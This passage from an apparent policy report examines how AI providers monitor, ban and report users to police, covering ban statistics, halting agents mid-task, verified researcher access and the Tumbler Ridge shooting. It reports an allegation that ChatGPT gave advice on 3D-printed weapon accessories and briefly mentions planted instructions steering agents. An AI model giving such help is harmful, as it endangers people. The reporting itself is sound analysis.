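| Reports to police on the company's own initiative | No count; two known cases | More than 200, July to September 2026 |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in those six months. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 1,300 full-time reviewers, so software probably made most of the decisions. The total is a poor measure of harmful use because it includes bans for breaking the company's terms or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason or product, so outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts ran agents.

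The figures also don't include an error rate. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans, because few people appealed. The true share of mistakes probably lies between the two, since people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal, while some innocent users open a new account instead. If the 11% applied to every ban, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in half a year.

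OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that government requests for the content of users' conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28 over the same period. OpenAI handed over data in one of the earlier ten.

### Cutting off the wrong account, or at the wrong moment

Suppose a thief steals the app company's API key on a Saturday night and uses it to attack a hospital. A monitor flags the traffic. If the provider bans the account, the attack stops, but so does every feature of the app that depends on the model, and the company's staff may not find out why until Monday. Cancelling only the stolen key would do less damage if the company uses different keys for different jobs. Blocking only the thief's sessions would do even less, but the provider has to be able to tell them apart from the company's.

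Blocking an agent can also leave a task half done, which can matter more than an unfinished answer in a chat. For example, the Frankfurt bank's coding agent might pause a payment job to repair it, and the provider might refuse the agent's next request before it restarts the job. The payments then don't go out. Commands the agent has already launched keep running on the customer's machine, where the provider can't stop them, and the agent doesn't get to record its progress for the next session.

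The provider can't see what it is interrupting, so it has to guess whether letting the agent run for a few more minutes would do more harm than stopping it suddenly. It could refuse new work and let the agent finish what it has started, or pause the session until someone at the customer approves the next step. Either would suit an agent repairing a bank's payments, but the extra minutes would help a thief copying a database.

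### Verified access for security researchers

Professional security testers send requests that look like an attacker's, and AI companies now let some of them identify themselves beforehand. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and approved users run into fewer blocks on security work. Anthropic announced a Cyber Verification Program in the spring, and it applies the same idea more strictly to Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use.

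Verification can make flags much more useful. In the earlier invented example, one attacker hid among 100 professionals who made the same requests, so each of the 101 accounts had about a 1% chance of being his. If 90 of the professionals verify themselves, 11 accounts remain and the chance for each rises to about 9%.

Verifying researchers' identities has limits, though. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bounties from companies he was extorting might have passed an identity check, and a verified researcher's stolen key is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. An identity document also doesn't show whether the target agreed to the test. A provider could ask for proof of consent, for example by having the target's owner place a code on the website under test, as other online services do to confirm who controls a site. This wouldn't work for researchers who hunt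 for bugs without a prior agreement, although many companies publish rules on which of their systems strangers may test.

Identity verification creates another sensitive record. OpenAI asks for a government-issued identity document when it verifies organisations that use its API. According to Constantin, it uses an outside company, Persona, for a different purpose, to confirm that a user wrongly treated as a teenager is an adult. A researcher who verifies her identity discloses her legal name, and her account may hold notes on unrepaired flaws in other people's software, a combination that would be very useful to a spy. Researchers who work under a pseudonym because they live under a hostile government have the most to lose, and may prefer to put up with the blocks.

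### Who should read the flagged text

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's similar system send the full alert to the customer. Anthropic accepts that human review still helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but its regulated customers wanted their own people to do it.

| | Provider's staff review | Customer's staff review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | They can stop traffic at once, but the flag waits in a queue with everybody else's | They can ask the employee directly and cancel the key, if someone is on duty |
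| Privacy | Strangers at another company read the text | Colleagues read it, and perhaps a manager |
| Independence | They have no part in the customer's conduct, though the company earns money from the account | They may be judging a colleague or their own boss |
| A guilty customer | Can't stop the review | Can call the flag a false alarm and say nothing |

Having the customer review flagged activity works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, but it is almost useless when the customer is a dating app studio that deceives its own users. It is only partly useful for a small firm with no security team, whose alerts may go unread all weekend. Anthropic offers customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, which suggests that such a firm could keep its own records and still have Anthropic review them.

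Privacy is also less clear-cut than the customers' argument implies. The engineer who drafted a letter to her doctor on the work agent might well prefer that a stranger in San Francisco read it rather than someone in her own office. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy, such as an auditor, would partly avoid both problems, but would cost more and add another company that handles the text.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

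None of this settles when a provider should go to the police. The case that has most shaped the debate involved a chatbot rather than an agent.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. Staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

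On 10 February 2026, the user, then 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before dying by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. Its head of global policy, O’Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that the company had found a second account belonging to the user after the user's name became public. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back had missed it.

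Much of the anger was about OpenAI not calling the police, but the second account may matter as much. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays an allegation from November that ChatGPT discussed violent fantasies and gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If those chats came after the June ban, they must have been on an account that OpenAI hadn't linked to the first. A reviewer who saw both accounts would have had a much stronger case for calling the police than the dozen employees had in June.

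The police also had information that OpenAI didn't, because officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report about violent chats might have meant more to them than the chats did to an OpenAI reviewer. It is impossible to say whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

### New rules, and the arrests that followed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it came across the account today. The company had already loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can treat a threat as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its automated flags are. Federal AI minister Evan Solomon said OpenAI would re-examine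 old flags under the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

OpenAI's chief executive apologised in April, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September, the province announced that it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify police. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

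OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many reports led to an arrest. One report led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. He was held for 54 days, then conditionally released. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

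Anthropic has reported at least two users to law enforcement, both described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and meant to attack the company's chief executive. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, a long delay if the threat was real. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a Florida woman wrote that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. A reviewer read the flagged messages, Anthropic reported them, and deputies arrested the woman, who said she used Claude as a diary.

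She faces a felony charge under a Florida law that, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, applies to written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A message to a chatbot might qualify only because the provider monitors it, since the provider's reviewers may be the only other people who could have seen it.

These rules don't fit agents well. Emergency disclosure at both companies depends on a risk of death or serious injury, and most of the agent campaigns described so far stole data or money. An agent's trace is in one way better evidence than a chat, since it shows what the agent did as well as what somebody wrote, but it is worse evidence of who was responsible. If the key was stolen, a report that names the account holder sends the police to the victim. The Brazilian lawyer's objection would also be stronger for agents, because a trace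 without the tool results can't show whether an order came from the user or from a planted instruction.

### Objections to wider reporting

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, law professor Geist (2026) responds to calls for new duties by arguing that making chatbot companies report more would push them to watch their users more closely. He sees no obvious reason why the duty would stop at chatbots, since nearly everything people write now passes through some technology company. He told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on email. In the same article, sociologist Mike Zajko says these companies already have great discretion over very sensitive information, and that requiring them to share it with police would make this worse.

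Flagging can also lead to reports on innocent people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their own child in the bath. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. With 300 million users, one wrong report for every 100,000 would send police to 3,000 innocent people.

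Solomon replied that a company's internal review is not enough when public safety is at stake. Others wanted law instead of promises, and two weeks after the shooting Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law. The comparison with email also fits this case badly, because OpenAI was already monitoring and its staff had read the messages. The remaining question was whether people who have read something alarming may keep it to themselves.

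Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting would have been better. He would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and he wants the process made public. That is a fair standard, but outsiders could not have applied it in June 2025, and it is still hard to apply. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing how many of its reports to police turn out to be justified. Brinsa found no published threshold at Anthropic.

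US law on child abuse images offers a compromise, since it requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A similar rule for threats of violence would answer part of Geist's objection. But it would also reward companies that choose not to look, and a provider with zero data retention would seldom have anything to report.

In Canada, Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Its regulator would take about 18 months to set up, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. The bill covers services open to the public that can maintain something like a human relationship. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler thinks the bill probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only a company's own staff can use. If so, it would exclude most of the coding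 agents that businesses run internally.
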